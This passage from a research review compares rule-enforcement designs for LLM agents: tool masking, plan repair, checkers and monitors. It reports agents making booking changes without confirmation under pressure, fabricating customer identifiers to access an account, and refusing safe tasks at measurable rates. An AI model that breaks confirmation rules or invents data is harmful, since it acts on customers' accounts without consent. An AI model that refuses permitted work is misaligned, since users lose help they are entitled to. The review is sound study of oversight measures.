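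Each planner tried each robot task only once, so the results are less decisive than they look. The combination and the language model got different results on five tasks, and the combination solved all five. If the two were equally good, all five differences would favor the same planner one time in 16. The version with repairs failed three tasks that the language model solved on its own. Either the repairs caused those failures or the results vary a lot from one attempt to the next.

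ALFWorld gives better evidence because it has many more tasks. About 23% of the actions GPT-4o suggested there had unmet preconditions, and the planner could repair 70% of those. These repairs account for nearly all the improvement with GPT-4o. With the weaker GPT-4o mini, repairs raised the success rate from 35% to 81%, and the search for complete plans raised it to 99%.

The combination also used less computing. On ten ALFWorld tasks, each repeated ten times, GPT-4o alone averaged 23,100 tokens per task, GPT-4o with repairs averaged 15,500, and the full combination averaged 3,800. This planner replaces model calls, whereas a reject-and-replan loop adds them.

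That saving depends on how much of the world the engineer has described. The planner found a complete plan for 94% of the ALFWorld tasks, but in fewer than 2% of its attempts on the harder tasks, where the language model had to choose about 65% of the actions itself. The repairs were still useful there, because the model often identified what to do next but left out an intermediate step.

### Customer service with and without a gate

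The rules for a customer-service agent concern permission and identity, which are harder to check than whether a robot is holding an apple. *Concordat* (2026) tests a system that in effect masks tools, hiding the ones for changing a booking until the customer has agreed to the change. Some of the simulated customers pressure the agent with replies such as "just do it and stop asking".

Under this pressure, an ordinary agent made changes without confirmation in 29 of 128 runs with Anthropic's Haiku model and 13 of 50 with GPT-4.1, while the masked agent never did. With Haiku, the masked agent passed seven fewer runs than the ordinary agent, a difference that could be due to chance.

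In 13 of the Haiku runs, the ordinary agent passed and the masked agent failed. In 11 of these, the ordinary agent had broken the rule, while the masked agent had handed the customer over to a person after several refusals. The benchmark scored the violation as a success and the handover as a failure, so part of the apparent drop in performance from enforcement came from penalizing the masked agent for obeying the policy.

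*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) helps to separate false rejects from ordinary variation by comparing an airline agent with and without a program that can refuse its tool calls. Without the program, the agent made unnecessary or incorrect calls in 54 of 100 runs. Ten runs succeeded only without the program, but in six of those the program had refused nothing, so at most four successes were lost to refusals. Before the test, however, the researchers had compared their rules with the benchmark's own solutions and deleted a refusal that those solutions contradicted. A company without such solutions to check against would probably block more legitimate requests.

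*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. This is the experiment with invented identifiers described in the discussion of false rejects. The researchers ran 2,970 conversations with two small open models and three designs: no checker, a checker with general instructions, and a checker that also had the company's policy. The table shows the results for the airline tasks.

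| Model and design | Tasks completed | Completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, no checker | 22.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, general checker | 25.3% | 0.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, checker with the policy | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4-9B, no checker | 28.7% | 0.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, general checker | 26.0% | 5.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, checker with the policy | 25.3% | 4.7% |

The agents completed almost nothing safely even without the checkers, so the checkers don't explain the low figures in the last column. The "tax" was mainly extra computing, since the designs with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

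This also wasn't hard enforcement, because the checker was the same language model as the agent, and after three rejections in a row the system let the last proposal through. That happened in only 28 conversations, so most violations got through because the checker approved them. In the retail tasks, 94% of the conversations with GPT-OSS-20B contained made-up data. In one, a customer declined to give any details, and the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account. The checker reportedly stopped 94% of unsafe actions in these tasks, but that figure probably doesn't include such cases. Sah and colleagues recommend a program that rejects any identifier the agent hasn't obtained from an earlier tool call.

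An agent may also drop a forbidden action without finding a permitted one. In *AgentLTL* (2026), models repeated a blocked call after a warning at most about 4% of the time for any type of rule. Sah and colleagues' agents failed to find a safe alternative after nearly 85% of interventions. The two studies used different models, but their results are compatible, because giving up a call is much easier than replacing it.

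*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) reports that a monitor reduced violations without significantly harming performance, even though the agents had already received the rules at every step. But the researchers avoided models capable enough that violations would be rare, so the results don't show how much a monitor would help the best current models.

### The designs side by side

In the table below, M marks a measured result and A marks an argument from how the design works. The figures come from different tasks, so a higher number in one row doesn't mean that design is better. The column on false rejects has only two measurements, and both count every safe task that a planner refused, whatever the reason.

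| Design and example | Violations | Task completion | False rejects | Run-time cost | Authoring cost | Unforeseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule program: the game programs in *AutoHarness* | None if the rules are right (A) | Reward of 0.870, against 0.673 for the model alone (M) | Legal options the author forgot (A) | Almost none (M) | 89 revisions per game; half of XCON's rules changed each year (M) | A symbolic planner alone failed 7 of 10 robot tasks (M) |
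| Language model without a checker | 23% and 26% of runs under pressure (M) | 5 of 10 robot tasks (M) | 16.5% of safe kitchen tasks refused (M) | No checks to run (A) | A few sentences in a prompt (A) | Can improvise, with no guarantee (A) |
| Network that learns the rules: Oswald and colleagues' learner | Possible (A) | 93.8% in the maze, against 88.8% (M) | No checker, but the network may avoid legal actions (A) | No checks to run (A) | The rules plus extra training (A) | Hard to predict (A) |
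| Mask: *Concordat* | 0 of 178 runs under pressure (M) | No significant change (M) | Any legal tool it hides by mistake (A) | A small test at each step (A) | A condition for each tool (A) | Hides a tool even when an exception would be sensible (A) |
| Override: Krasowski and colleagues' replacement | None (M) | More reward than masking or projection on the drone (M) | Safe actions it can't verify (A) | A calculation at each step (A) | A model of the machine and its disturbances (A) | No guarantee outside the model (A) |
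| Repair: Byrd and colleagues' combination | None if the description is right (A) | 10 of 10 robot tasks (M) | Needless extra steps if a precondition is wrong (A) | 84% fewer tokens than the model alone (M) | Preconditions and effects of every action (A) | 15 of 16 harder tasks solved (M) |
| Loop: the checkers in *AutoHarness* | No illegal moves in 145 games (M) | Reward of 0.745, against 0.673 (M) | Possible, and training doesn't correct them (A) | Another model call per rejection (A) | 14.5 revisions per game (M) | A changed rule needs new training (A) |
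| Loop with explanations: Wu and colleagues' VIRF | 0% of plans (M) | 77.3% (M) | 20.2% of safe tasks refused (M) | 1.1 corrections per safely completed task (M) | 105 rules that experts wrote or checked (M) | 11% of plans hazardous without the hand-written rules (M) |
| Loop with local repair: SAGE | Possible, since the model revises a step only once (A) | Checker made no difference on an outside benchmark (M) | Likely if its record is out of date (A) | About seven times the tokens of a one-call plan (M) | About 250 lines of code (M) | Accepts legal steps with the wrong object (A) |
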